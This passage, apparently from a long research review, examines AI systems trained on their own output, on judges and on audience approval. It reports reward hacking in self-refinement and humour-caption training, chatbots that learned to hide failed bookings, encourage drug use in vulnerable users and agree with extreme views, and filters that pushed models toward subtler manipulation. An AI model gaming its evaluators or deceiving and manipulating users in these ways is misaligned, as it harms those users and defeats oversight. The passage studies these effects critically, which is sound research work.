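Actual retraining changed the output much more slowly than the idealised model predicts. At these settings, perfect retraining would raise the share of airplane images from 10% to about 94% in one round, but a second kind of image generator had reached only about 59% after ten rounds. Its images became blurry as it trained on its own output, which lowered the classifier's confidence about what they showed. The joke calculation also assumes perfect retraining, so it may overstate how quickly the output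 changes.

Wei and colleagues also ran a text experiment with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and AG News, a collection of news items about world affairs, sports, business and technology. In each round, the model wrote 5,000 texts and trained on the 2,500 that simulated users selected. When those users preferred sports, sports made up more than 90% of the output by the tenth round. Reference data reduced the drift, but GPT-2's output did not match the topic mix of its training data, even when it trained only on equal amounts of the four topics. In one comparison, a quarter of the reference items were world news, but world news made up only about 12% of the output, whether reference data was half or 90% of the training mix. So an operator who controls the training mix can't assume that the output will match it.

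The composition of the reference data mattered in the image experiments. The researchers wanted each of four protected classes, out of ten, to keep at least 8% of the output. These classes kept only 5.9% to 7.7% each when half the mix was reference data with all ten classes equally represented. Reference data made up almost entirely of the four protected classes met the target, even though it was only a third of the mix.

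The method for choosing that mix assumes the worst case, in which selection removes every protected item from the selected data and only those in the reference data remain. For the jokes, if half of each round's data is reference data with the original toxic share of 34.5%, then non-toxic jokes make up at least 32.7% of the training set, and no evaluator could push the toxic share above 67.3%.

These experiments used a formula as the audience instead of people. Its tastes concerned topics and objects, which a classifier can recognise more easily than a stereotype. Wei and colleagues cite research in which biased writing assistants shifted people's opinions, but they assumed the rule for how tastes change and how fast they do.

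### When pipelines train on each other's output

A joke generator that trains on web text will also train on jokes that other generators wrote and other audiences selected. In *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026) studied two models that train on real data, their own output and each other's output.

Both models provably settle if each one's share of real data is above some threshold, assuming that the training problem has a single best solution and that small changes in the data cause only small changes in the model. Large neural networks usually violate the first assumption, so the result is at best a guide to how they behave.

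In a single loop, more curation brings a model closer to its users' taste. With two models, more curation can have the opposite effect, because changing one model alters the other, whose output then becomes training data for the first. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a text model and an image model. Extra curated text pushes the text model partly in the direction its users want, but once the two models reach equilibrium, those users are worse off.

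The paper's example is flawed because its models would never reach the balance point. With the numbers it uses, each exchange between the models multiplies some deviations from that point by about −1.64, so the models would overshoot further each time. A simulation with weaker links between the models provides better evidence. There, more curation for one model continued to help that model but made the other worse when the link was strong enough.

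Zhang and colleagues also trained two image generators for audiences with opposite tastes, one preferring warm colours and the other cool ones. Half of each round's data was real and half was curated. They then added curated images to the warm-colour model's data until these made up 60% of it. The extra curation brought the model closer to its audience's taste when at most 30% of its synthetic training images came from the other model, but moved it further away when that share was larger.

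Something similar could happen if a family website and an adult humour forum trained their text generators on each other's jokes. As the website added more audience-approved jokes to its training data, its own jokes might become cruder, because the forum's audience had approved many of the additions. The website's jokes could also make the forum's milder.

Ordinary tests may miss such effects. In a text experiment, one model summarised long articles and another paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on data from the other. Each model's score on its own task hardly changed, but its score on the other task's inputs improved. If a joke generator picked up harmful behaviour from another model, tests on its usual prompts might also miss it.

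### Toxicity over several rounds

The retraining experiments by the Ferbach, Wei and Zhang groups measured image classes, colours, news topics and task scores, but not toxicity or stereotypes. These experiments support the mechanism behind the joke calculation but did not test its numbers. Zhang's group also cites a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues in which repeated retraining, combined with feedback from deployment, amplified language models' preference bias.

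Taori and Hashimoto measured toxicity round by round in *Data Feedback Loops* (2022). Their language models completed prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, and the completions went back into the training data. A separate classifier marked which outputs were toxic. With beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation, toxicity fell over the rounds because the completions were less toxic than the original dataset. With nucleus sampling, which picks at random among the likelier words, toxicity was more stable.

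No evaluator chose among the completions, so the experiment shows the effect of repeated retraining without selection. Training a model on its own output moved toxicity towards whatever the model already tended to write, and did not by itself raise it. In a pipeline with an evaluator, this tendency could add to the effect of selection or cancel part of it. A generator that avoids toxic text might lose some toxicity in each retraining while selection by humour score adds some back.

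### Revising a draft against a judge

A loop can also run without retraining, when a model repeatedly revises text using a judge's feedback. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 23 personal essays from students' college applications. One copy of a model acted as the author and another as the judge, both with the same rubric. The judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, the author rewrote it, and the cycle ran five times. The researchers used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

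Three people with a background in the humanities scored each version using the same rubric. Nobody scored more than one version from the same run of revisions. A third copy of the model, the offline judge, also scored each version but couldn't see the earlier drafts and comments.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. After the revisions, the judge's scores were much higher than the readers', and the readers' scores fell in the last round. The offline judge, which was the same model but took no part in the revisions, gave scores that stayed close to the readers'. The inflated scores must therefore have come from taking part in the revisions, not from a general inability to judge essays.

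Pan and colleagues varied how many previous rounds the author and the judge could see. The scores diverged clearly when both saw the same number of rounds, and they diverged more with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The researchers suspect that two copies of a model with the same history come to misread the rubric in the same ways. But each setting had only 23 essays, so the study could have missed a smaller gap.

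With GPT-3.5, the judge and the readers both saw continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, the readers saw either no further gains after the first revision or a decline in later ones. With GPT-4, the judge was still too generous, but the readers' scores rose in the later rounds.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, found similar inflation even when the model saw only the latest draft and comments. They had six language models revise their work for up to ten rounds on translation, writing with required words, and mathematics. Self-bias, which they defined as the average difference between the score a model gives its own text and the text's true quality, generally grew over the rounds in all three tasks.

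For translations from Yoruba into English, where scores ran from −25 to 0, a graduate student checked 50 examples from the first draft and from the tenth revision:

| Model | Self-bias in first draft | Self-bias after ten revisions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |

One of the sentences was about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes. GPT-4's first translation described four rats that had developed the disease, and both GPT-4 and the human rater gave it −11. After two revisions, the translation was worded slightly more formally but still described four rats that developed diabetes. The human score was again −11, while GPT-4 gave the translation a perfect 0.

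Part of this growth may come from the selection rule rather than favouritism. The procedure accepted a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous draft. Even a judge that made only random errors, with no preference for its own work, would sometimes overrate a draft, and the rule would keep those drafts. The same thing happens when a model picks the best of many candidates. When LLaMA2-7B chose among 32 of its own translations, its self-bias was 20.9, compared with 8.75 when it scored a single one.

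Neither study measured harm, but the acceptance rule could affect how many harmful jokes survive. A harmless revision replaces a stereotyped joke only if it scores higher, so a stereotyped joke that the judge overrated could survive every later round, even if the judge scored harmless and stereotyped jokes equally on average. Overrated harmless jokes could survive in the same way, so the rule would raise the share of harmful jokes only if the judge favoured stereotypes or made larger errors when scoring them.

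The translation improved when Xu and colleagues replaced the model's own comments with those of a scoring system that could compare each draft with a correct translation. GPT-4 then fixed the error about the mice in two revisions, and the human score rose from −11 to −1. A joke has no correct version, so the closest equivalent would be ratings from people who had not seen the earlier drafts.

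## Experiments that train models on audience approval

Few of the retraining experiments described so far measured harm, so evidence about it has to come from experiments in which a language model writes for an audience, trains on the audience's reactions, and is then checked for deception or other harmful content. These experiments nearly always used simulated audiences.

### Two messages and twenty readers

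El and Zou gave two openly available models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, three writing tasks: sales pitches for electronics sold on Amazon, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and 1,024 for testing. They instructed the models to be persuasive but stick to the source. For posts, the aim was to get "the most likes, while staying faithful to the facts".

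OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played all 20 simulated readers, who chose between two messages based on the same source text and commented on both. Their personas came from short character biographies. The paper's two examples are Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a washed-up actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*.

The simpler training method is the rejection fine-tuning described earlier, which uses only the winning message and the reasoning the model wrote before it. A second method, text feedback, starts from the same loss, written here as L_RFT, and adds the readers' comments:

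L_TFB = L_RFT − λ · [log π(t₁ | a, m₁, m₂) + … + log π(t₂₀ | a, m₁, m₂)]

The comments are t₁ to t₂₀, the source text is a, the two messages are m₁ and m₂, and λ is a weight, which El and Zou set to 1. As before, π is the probability that the model assigns to a text. With text feedback, the model learns to write like the winning messages and also to predict what each reader would say about both messages.

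Each model went through its training data once, so the experiment can show the effect of one round of training on winners, but not whether that effect grows over further rounds.

### Gains and harms side by side

After training, simulated readers again chose between messages, this time comparing each trained model with its untrained version on the test texts. The gains in the table below are percentage points above 50%, so a gain of 7.5 means that readers chose the trained model's message 57.5% of the time. This result appears in the abstract as a "7.5% engagement boost", but it measures a preference between two posts about the same article, not an increase in likes.

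To measure harm, El and Zou gave each message and its source text to GPT-4o with a question about one type of harm. They call these questions probes. The last three columns show the share of messages that each probe flagged:

| Harm | Model | Gain, winners only / with comments | Untrained | Winners only | With comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | Qwen | +0.1 / +0.5 | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
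| Misrepresentation (sales) | Llama | +6.3 / +5.9 | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populism (elections) | Qwen | +2.4 / +3.0 | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| Populism (elections) | Llama | +4.2 / +4.9 | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation (elections) | Qwen | +2.4 / +3.0 | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Disinformation (elections) | Llama | +4.2 / +4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Unsafe encouragement (posts) | Qwen | +5.4 / +7.5 | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
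| Unsafe encouragement (posts) | Llama | +2.8 / +2.4 | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Disinformation (posts) | Qwen | +5.4 / +7.5 | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Disinformation (posts) | Llama | +2.8 / +2.4 | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 of 1,024 posts. Llama's share fell from 7.78% to 5.53% on the same task, although its posts also became more popular.

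El and Zou average the relative changes for this probe and get +71.1%, a figure strongly influenced by Qwen's low starting point. If we average the shares instead, disinformation across the two models rises from 4.7% to about 5.2%, a relative increase of 11%.

The abstract also combines results from different training runs. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the gain comes from the Llama model trained only on winners, and the rise comes from the Llama model trained with comments. That rise amounts to about three more deceptive pitches out of 1,024. For elections, the gain comes from a Llama model, while the increases in disinformation and populism come from a Qwen model. Only the social media figures all come from the same trained model.

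With so few flagged messages, chance could explain many of the changes. In a simple test that treats each set of 1,024 messages as a separate random sample, only three of the 20 changes in the table are statistically significant. Two are the increases in disinformation in Qwen's posts, and the third is the decrease in disinformation in Llama's posts after training with comments. The paper's margins of error don't help much here because they come from running the probes three times on the same messages, not from training the models again.

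Harm rose in nine of the ten rows, and this overall direction is harder to attribute to chance. If the rows were independent and each was equally likely to rise or fall, at least nine would go the same way only about 2% of the time. But the rows are not fully independent, because two probes examined the same campaign statements and two examined the same posts.

### What the probes count

The probe labels a message "disinformation" if it introduces numbers or quantitative claims missing from the source text. It would flag a correct figure that the model drew from elsewhere, but not a false claim without a number.

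One example in the paper is a post about a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan. The source article reported at least 78 deaths. The untrained model gave no number, the model trained on winners correctly wrote "at least 78", and the model trained with comments wrote 80.

The populism probe checks for charged phrases such as "take back" and "the system is broken". Its wording makes no exception for phrases that come from the candidate's own biography. The misrepresentation probe is harder to interpret because it checks whether a pitch recommends, justifies or plays down unfair or deceptive conduct, and a pitch can mislead buyers without doing any of these. In the paper's example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone although the product description didn't mention the material.

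El and Zou checked the probes by labelling 20 messages for each one by hand. Four of the probes matched the human labels on 18 of the 20 messages, and the one for unsafe encouragement matched on 16. That is good agreement, but the sample was half positive and half negative, whereas most of these harms are rare in the real output. Ten harmless messages per probe are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 2%, which would be enough to produce every flag on the untrained Qwen's pitches and posts. (The paper is unclear about whether the probe or the human labels decided which messages counted as positive. If it was the probe, most of its flags were correct, which would be more reassuring.)

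### A second set of readers

El and Zou repeated the experiment with a second simulated audience. Instead of a biography, each reader had an age, a sex, an education level, an income level and an urban or rural home. The models' win rates improved at least as much on average in sales and elections, and by about the same amount in social media. The effects on harm were less consistent. This table gives the average relative change over both models and both training methods:

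| Harm | Readers with biographies | Readers with demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation (sales) | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populism (elections) | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation (elections) | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Unsafe encouragement (posts) | +22.1% | −5.7% |
| Disinformation (posts) | +71.1% | +9.2% |

El and Zou conclude that the effects on populism and misrepresentation are robust and that the other effects depend on the audience. They suggest that populist language may appeal to many kinds of reader, while some other rhetoric works only on readers with certain views. This is possible, but differences between the untrained models' results explain part of the contrast.

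The writing instructions don't mention the audience, so the untrained models should produce about the same amount of disinformation in both experiments. Untrained Qwen's share was 1.66% in the first and 2.70% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Training with comments brought Qwen to 4.79% both times, so the relative increase was 188.6% in the first experiment and 77.4% in the second only because the starting shares differed.

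The two starting points average 2.2%, less than half of 4.79%, so the increase with this training method appears to be real. The effect of training Qwen on winners only is less clear, because its disinformation rose with the first audience and fell slightly with the second. Llama's decrease was also much smaller in the second experiment, where training with comments took its rate from 5.86% to 5.66%.

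### Whether readers rewarded the harm

Messages became more popular and more harmful in most cases, but this doesn't establish that readers preferred the harmful ones. Some of the gains are too large for the flagged messages to explain fully. A message that wins every contest does 50 points better than an even result. If 4.79% of messages are flagged and always win, they add 0.0479 × 50 = 2.4 points to the average gain. Qwen's posts gained 7.5 points, so at least 5.1 points came from unflagged posts.

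For Llama's pitches after training on winners, flagged messages could account for at most 1.2 of the 6.3 points. The calculation rules out little for populism, because populism appears in about a quarter or more of campaign statements. It also assumes that the probes found all the harm, but unflagged posts may contain false claims that don't involve numbers.

Another explanation is that readers like specific details, and a model that adds more details will get some of them wrong. In the Quetta example, both trained models added a death toll, one of which was wrong. If this is what happened, the false number was a side effect of a style that readers preferred. The harmful share would still rise, but an operator might be able to remove false details without losing much popularity.

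Two further tests would help to settle this. One is to count how often readers chose the flagged message in all pairs where only one was flagged, which would measure the scoring advantage directly. The other is to train a model on randomly chosen messages instead of winners. The paper compares trained models only with untrained ones, so some of the changes may come from fine-tuning a model on its own output rather than from readers' preferences.

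### A test with real shoppers

El and Zou also tested Llama's sales pitches on people. They recruited 40 participants online and kept the 38 who passed attention checks. Each participant compared about 25 pairs of pitches, one from the untrained model and one from the model trained with comments, and chose the one that made them more likely to buy the product. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to its 55.9% with simulated readers.

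El and Zou report that a difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.00016), but their test treats the 925 choices as independent, even though they came from only 38 people and 49 pairs of pitches. If people who saw the same pair tended to agree even modestly (a correlation of about 0.15), the result would be only borderline significant. The result still suggests that the simulated readers were a reasonable guide to what people like in a sales pitch.

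The test provides almost no evidence about deception. Only 2.6% of this model's pitches were flagged for misrepresentation, so about one flagged pitch would be expected among the 49 pairs. Participants also had no way to check whether a product had the features mentioned in its pitch. Real buyers sometimes discover later that a feature is missing and return the product. El and Zou acknowledge that real users may penalise fabricated information.

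### Training on thumbs up and thumbs down

A year before *Moloch's Bargain*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots on the approval of simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started with Llama 3 8B, which had already gone through safety training. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, who rated its replies, and the researchers retrained it on the replies with especially good or bad ratings. They repeated this loop until the ratings stopped improving, keeping the simulated users the same throughout.

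The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, needs only examples labelled good or bad, so it suits the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in chatbots. The researchers created four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Supporting a harmful desire, such as using drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
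| Advice | A harmful choice that the user then enjoyed | To leave out the risks |
| Politics | Agreeing with the user | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

The experiment shows that if approval favours harmful replies, a fairly simple training method can find and exploit this despite earlier safety training. It doesn't show that real people reward this behaviour, because the users' preferences were part of the design. Williams and colleagues describe the advice scenario as unrealistic. The booking scenario is the most convincing because it doesn't require unusual users. Anyone might approve of a confirmation without knowing that the booking had failed.

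### When only 2% of users are vulnerable

Because most people would disapprove of a therapist who encouraged drug use, Williams and colleagues reran the therapy scenario with two groups of users. A small group had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and approved of harmful encouragement. The other users were independent and preferred sensible advice. Even when the vulnerable group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

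A simplified example shows why training on user approval leads models to target vulnerable users. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and approve only of harmful replies, while the other 98% approve only of good ones. A model that gives everyone harmful replies gets 2% approval, and one that gives everyone good replies gets 98%. A model that can tell the groups apart can reach 100%, but only by giving harmful replies to the vulnerable users.

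The two groups' backgrounds made them easy to distinguish, but the researchers report that the result also held when the backgrounds did not describe the vulnerable users as gullible. The finding applies to systems that adapt their text to each reader, since a pipeline that publishes the same joke to everyone can't target particular readers.

The harmful share can hide harm concentrated in a small group. If 2% of users are vulnerable, a model that harmed all of them and nobody else would have a harmful share of 2%, similar to some of the figures for El and Zou's untrained models. An auditor would need to examine the vulnerable group separately to see the problem.

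Standard safety tests did not reveal the harmful behavior either. Williams and colleagues ran two benchmarks for sycophancy and one for toxicity. Scores often changed little even when all users rewarded harmful replies, and with 2% vulnerable users in the therapy scenario, they did not differ from the original model's. This is unsurprising for toxicity, since a reply can encourage someone to take drugs without being rude.

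When the researchers let the trained models write out their reasoning before replying, the models usually justified harmful replies as good for the user, although their training had not included such reasoning. Williams and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so it is weak evidence of an intention to manipulate.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm while still training on user approval. The first was to add examples from two public safety datasets to every round of training. Even when these examples made up 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy scenario. However, they improved the model's benchmark scores, so a developer who relied on benchmarks might have thought the problem was solved.

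This seems to conflict with the theory of repeated retraining, in which a large amount of reference data limits how far a generator can drift, probably because the safety data came from different kinds of conversation. A model can learn to refuse dangerous requests in general and still learn to encourage a particular kind of user in a therapy session. The theory, however, assumes that the reference data and the selected data have opposing effects on the same outputs.

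In the second approach, GPT-4o mini checked conversations and removed harmful ones before training. The researchers tested four versions, including one that rated harm from 1 to 5 and removed anything above 2, and one that kept the harmful replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version was clearly best.

Filtering failed for two reasons. In the therapy and political scenarios, the filter detected most harmful replies, but the model learned from the borderline ones that passed and still behaved harmfully. In the booking and advice scenarios, the filter had trouble detecting the harm at all. Filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, perhaps by mentioning bad weather at the destination. This also avoided the bad ratings that followed a failed booking and was harder to identify as manipulation.

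No real users took part, partly because deploying such models would have been costly and ethically difficult. The researchers instead cite a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, which found that training on human feedback can lead models to mislead the people who evaluate their answers to factual and coding questions. Misleading people about whether an answer is correct is less serious than encouraging drug use, but that study involved real people.

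### A caption writer and its judge

Unlike these two studies, *Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals* (Lange, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, trained a model to be funny, using captions for the *New Yorker* cartoon contest. The evaluator was a humour judge trained on pairs of human-written captions that readers had rated. It scores each caption and converts the scores of two captions into the probability that people will prefer one to the other, using the same formula as Ferbach and colleagues' model of a user's choice.

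On cartoons it had not seen before, the judge picked the funnier caption in 65% of pairs. It was much worse at ranking all the captions for a cartoon, with a Kendall's tau of 0.13 (1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is an unrelated one).

Some of the judge's scores depended on things unrelated to humour. It tended to give low scores to captions containing an @ sign, which usually introduced the submitter's name. When Lange removed the sign and everything after it from 642 captions, 70.5% of them scored higher. The judge also gave generic captions higher scores than some that readers had preferred for a joke about a specific detail in the drawing.

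Lange first trained the generator, Qwen3-4B, on nearly 70,000 of the highest-rated human captions and then used reinforcement learning to raise its score. The model wrote eight captions for each cartoon, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Some versions used only the judge's score, while others added a measure that rewarded captions that were surprising but relevant to the cartoon, or used that measure instead.

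None of the versions became funnier. The judge's average score was 0.847 before reinforcement learning and between 0.847 and 0.848 afterwards. Different versions wrote exactly the same caption about 70% of the time.

Lange then tried larger training steps, which raised the judge's average score to as much as 1.09 but made the captions useless. The model wrote the same thing for all 44 test cartoons, such as repetitions of "sorry" or "myth", or only blank space. This is obvious reward hacking, since the judge scored these outputs higher than real captions.

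Adding examples of such nonsense, labelled as not funny, to the judge's training data taught it to recognise those examples, but its accuracy at comparing human captions fell from 81% to 62%. Some nonsense captions still beat real ones.

Lange also tested repeated rounds with a different method, which trains the model to prefer its highest-scoring captions to its lowest-scoring ones. The first round raised a combined score for humour, surprise and relevance, but humour itself hardly improved. The second and third rounds reversed most of the gain in the combined score.

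A study with 46 people confirmed that the training had not worked. For each of 20 cartoons, the participants ranked a highly rated human caption, a caption from the model before reinforcement learning and one from the model afterwards. The human caption came first 66.4% of the time, the earlier model's 18.9% and the later model's 14.7%. When they compared the two models directly, they preferred the earlier one in 51.8% of cases, which was not a significant difference.

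The judge had a very different view. It preferred the later model's captions to human ones about 60% of the time, while people did so only 21% of the time. (The comparison is not exact, because the study used only top-rated human captions and the judge's comparison used a wider sample.)

Lange reports no measure of offence or toxicity, so the results can't show whether training on humour scores makes jokes more harmful. The closest figures come from a manual classification of 1,400 captions for two cartoons, in which only 14 captions were based on feeling superior to someone and two on a benign violation. These counts combine all versions of the model, including the one from before reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether the reward changed anything. *New Yorker* captions are also milder to begin with than jokes from Reddit.

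In a second experiment, the model changed one word in news headlines to make them funny. The results suggest how such a judge might come to reward an offensive joke. The training data contained many jokes about Donald Trump's hair, and the models learned to use words like "hair" and "toupee" in unrelated headlines. Given a headline about German police preventing a major terrorist attack by a Syrian suspect, every version of the model replaced "attack" with "toupee", and the judge gave the result a high humour score.

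## Systems trained on real clicks, ratings and conversation length

Several companies have trained text systems on the behavior of real readers and users. Most of the evidence about these systems comes from the companies themselves, which measured engagement on a larger scale than any laboratory study could and published mainly those results. Outsiders have measured some evaluators using public records of clicks. The rest of the evidence is inferred from incentives. If sensational text gets clicks, a system rewarded for clicks should learn to write it.

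### Headlines

Between 2013 and 2015, the publisher Upworthy routinely showed readers different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. *LOLA* (2024) combined a language model's predictions with live testing to choose among headlines. It drew on 17,618 of the Upworthy tests, with 277 million views and 3.7 million clicks.

*Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) used the same archive to test evaluators. Each test pair differed only in the headline, with the same article, image and opening paragraph. Asked which headline it would click, the language model Qwen3-8B picked the winner 53.7% of the time, and the much stronger Claude Opus 5.5 picked it 72.1% of the time. After training on Upworthy's clicks, Qwen3-8B reached 86.5%. These pairs all had a statistically clear winner, which makes the task easier than a newsroom's. When the trained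 model had to choose among all the headlines for an article, about four on average, it picked the best one 46% of the time.

Training on clicks corrects an evaluator's errors but not the audience's habits, and Jung and An note that readers may dislike clickbait and still click it. In one of their pairs, a headline that withheld a superhero's name got a click rate of 1.20%, while one that named Batman got 0.27%. This pair isn't typical, because they chose it only from pairs that both prompted models got wrong. But the untrained Qwen model favoured headlines phrased as questions, a familiar clickbait device, and these got fewer clicks. A generator trained on Upworthy's clicks might therefore learn to avoid at least one kind of clickbait.

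In *Clickbait?*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019) trained a headline generator with a reward based on comments rather than clicks. They first trained an evaluator to distinguish headlines that had attracted many comments from plain machine-written summaries, then used its score as the reward. People judged 60.8% of the resulting headlines sensational. Because the researchers were aiming for sensationalism, this shows that a generator can follow such a reward, but not that a reward for clicks would lead to sensational headlines without that aim. Maximising the score alone produced unnatural phrases, so they combined it with ordinary training on existing headlines.

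*The Style-Content Duality of Attractiveness* (2020) describes a generator of attractive headlines and acknowledges that some of its output can be clickbait. *LLM-guided headline rewriting for clickability enhancement without clickbait* (2026) treats clickbait as legitimate ways of attracting attention taken too far. On that view, no sharp line separates a good headline from clickbait, and a generator could drift gradually from one to the other. Training on clicks could plausibly cause this drift, but Jung and An's click-trained evaluator only ranked existing headlines, and the 2019 generator had a reward designed for sensationalism.

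### Advertisements on Facebook

Meta offers Facebook advertisers a tool that suggests new versions of their ad text. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained the tool's language model on past clicks. Advertisers had long been testing several human-written texts for the same ad, with the same image and target audience. These tests supplied about 7 million pairs of texts with known click-through rates (the share of views that led to a click), and Meta used the pairs to train an evaluator to predict which text had the higher rate.

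On new pairs, it was right only about 57% of the time. Noise in the data is probably part of the reason. A text needed just 2,000 views to be included, which at a 3% click-through rate means about 60 clicks, give or take 8, so chance must have decided many of the pairs.

The generator was a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, already trained to imitate a set of curated ads. Jiang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to raise its score, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model and a second penalty for length, because the model otherwise tended to write long ads. After a certain number of training steps, the text became irrelevant or repetitive, though further training could still raise the score. They attribute this to reward hacking. To choose which version to use, they relied partly on a second evaluator, trained on different data, and a small set of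 human judgements.

Meta then ran a ten-week test in early 2024 with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. About half got the new model, and the rest got one trained only to imitate curated ads. Click-through rates were about 3.3% with the new model and 3.1% with the other, a relative difference of 6.7%. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 13% for that difference, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

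Some of the gain may come from the number of ad variations rather than better wording. Advertisers with the new model created 19.9 variations on average instead of 16.8, for about the same number of ads. This gave Facebook's delivery system, which favours the variations that perform best, more to choose from.

The study measured clicks, views, and the numbers of ads and variations, but not whether the new ads exaggerated more than the old ones. An invented discount would probably attract clicks, which is a reason to expect more deception. But advertisers choose which suggestions to run and can edit them first, and some would reject a promise they couldn't keep. The 6.7% gain could have come with more deceptive ads, fewer, or the same number.

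The training was also a single round on historical data. Jiang and colleagues suggest that future versions could learn from the performance of machine-written ads, which would make the process a closed loop.

### Posts for Bluesky

Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, built a small prototype that writes posts about news articles for the social network Bluesky. It learns from the reactions to existing posts, which it combines into one number:

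engagement = 9 × reposts + 4 × replies + likes

Krishnan and Evans subtract the author's average score on recent posts, so that an ordinary post from a popular account doesn't look like a success. This addresses a problem with the Chirper data, where popular accounts were hard to separate from popular posts. But the formula doesn't distinguish friendly replies from angry ones. A post with 20 angry replies and no other reactions scores 80, the same as a post with 80 likes.

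To score a new draft y, the system compares it with every past post y′:

R(y) = max [similarity(y, y′) × success(y′)]

Success is the adjusted engagement, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A draft therefore does well if it closely resembles a single hit, whether or not it is accurate. In one example from the paper, DoorDash was buying the delivery company Deliveroo for $3.9 billion, but the untrained model wrote that Deliveroo was making the offer. The trained model made the same error and added that the price was like buying 3.9 billion cookies. Krishnan and Evans present the trained model's version as an improvement because it was more specific and engaging.

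The model also learned to avoid penalties without writing good posts. In an early run, after about 100 training steps, it wrote the same title and link in all eight drafts for an article. When the researchers penalised such shortcuts heavily, it began repeating its own instructions.

The reported improvements come from six test prompts. For example, the share of complete responses rose from 67% to 100%, which would be a change from four to six if there was one response per prompt. Krishnan and Evans call these results preliminary. They had not yet tested how the posts performed on Bluesky, so the prototype provides no evidence that training on engagement increased engagement or harm. They warn that a model trained only on engagement may produce sensational, controversial or clickbait posts. This warning is based on incentives rather than test results, although it comes from people who were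 building such a system.

### Chatbots that keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app on which people chat with artificial friends, mentors and fictional characters. In a 2023 experiment, the company used best-of-n selection to make these conversations longer. A generator wrote four possible replies to each message, and an evaluator chose one (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, 2023). The generator was GPT-J, an openly available model that the company had trained further on novels because ordinary conversation data made it bland.

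The evaluator, a version of GPT-2, learned from the app's own records. One set of labels assumed that a reply was engaging if the user kept talking. With the settings that worked best, the last two replies in a conversation counted as failures and all earlier replies as successes. Another set of labels counted a reply as a failure if the user pressed the button for a different one. Irvine and colleagues compared evaluators trained on each signal, and on both together, with a chatbot that had no evaluator:

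| What the evaluator predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| User continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The evaluator that lengthened conversations most raised user retention the least. Each retention figure has a margin of about 4.5 points, so the order is not completely certain, but it suggests that long conversations are not always the ones people value. According to the paper's abstract, a 70% increase in conversation length translates into a retention gain of more than 30%, but in this experiment the evaluator with the 30.3% gain made conversations only 16.8% longer.

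Star ratings were less useful. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84.3% of the messages they rated, and an evaluator trained to predict four-star ratings had no clear effect on conversation length. One that predicted ratings of three or more stars lengthened conversations by nearly 10%.

Choosing from 16 replies instead of four made conversations another 13.6% longer. Chai kept to four because generating more replies took more computing power and time, and each extra second of waiting shortened conversations by about 3%.

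Irvine and colleagues evaluated the chatbots by conversation length, requests for new replies, star ratings and retention, so their results don't show whether the selected replies were more harmful. The labels give some cause for concern because a suggestion to get some sleep counts as a failure if the user follows it, while a reply that upsets the user enough to provoke an argument may count as a success. But users may leave after an abusive reply or ask for a different one, and the evaluator would then learn to give abusive replies low scores.

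Chai published the anonymised conversations and labels, so an independent researcher could use a toxicity detector to mark the replies and compare how often users continued after toxic and harmless ones. The company also released its models, so the researcher could check whether the evaluator scores the toxic replies higher, and by how much.

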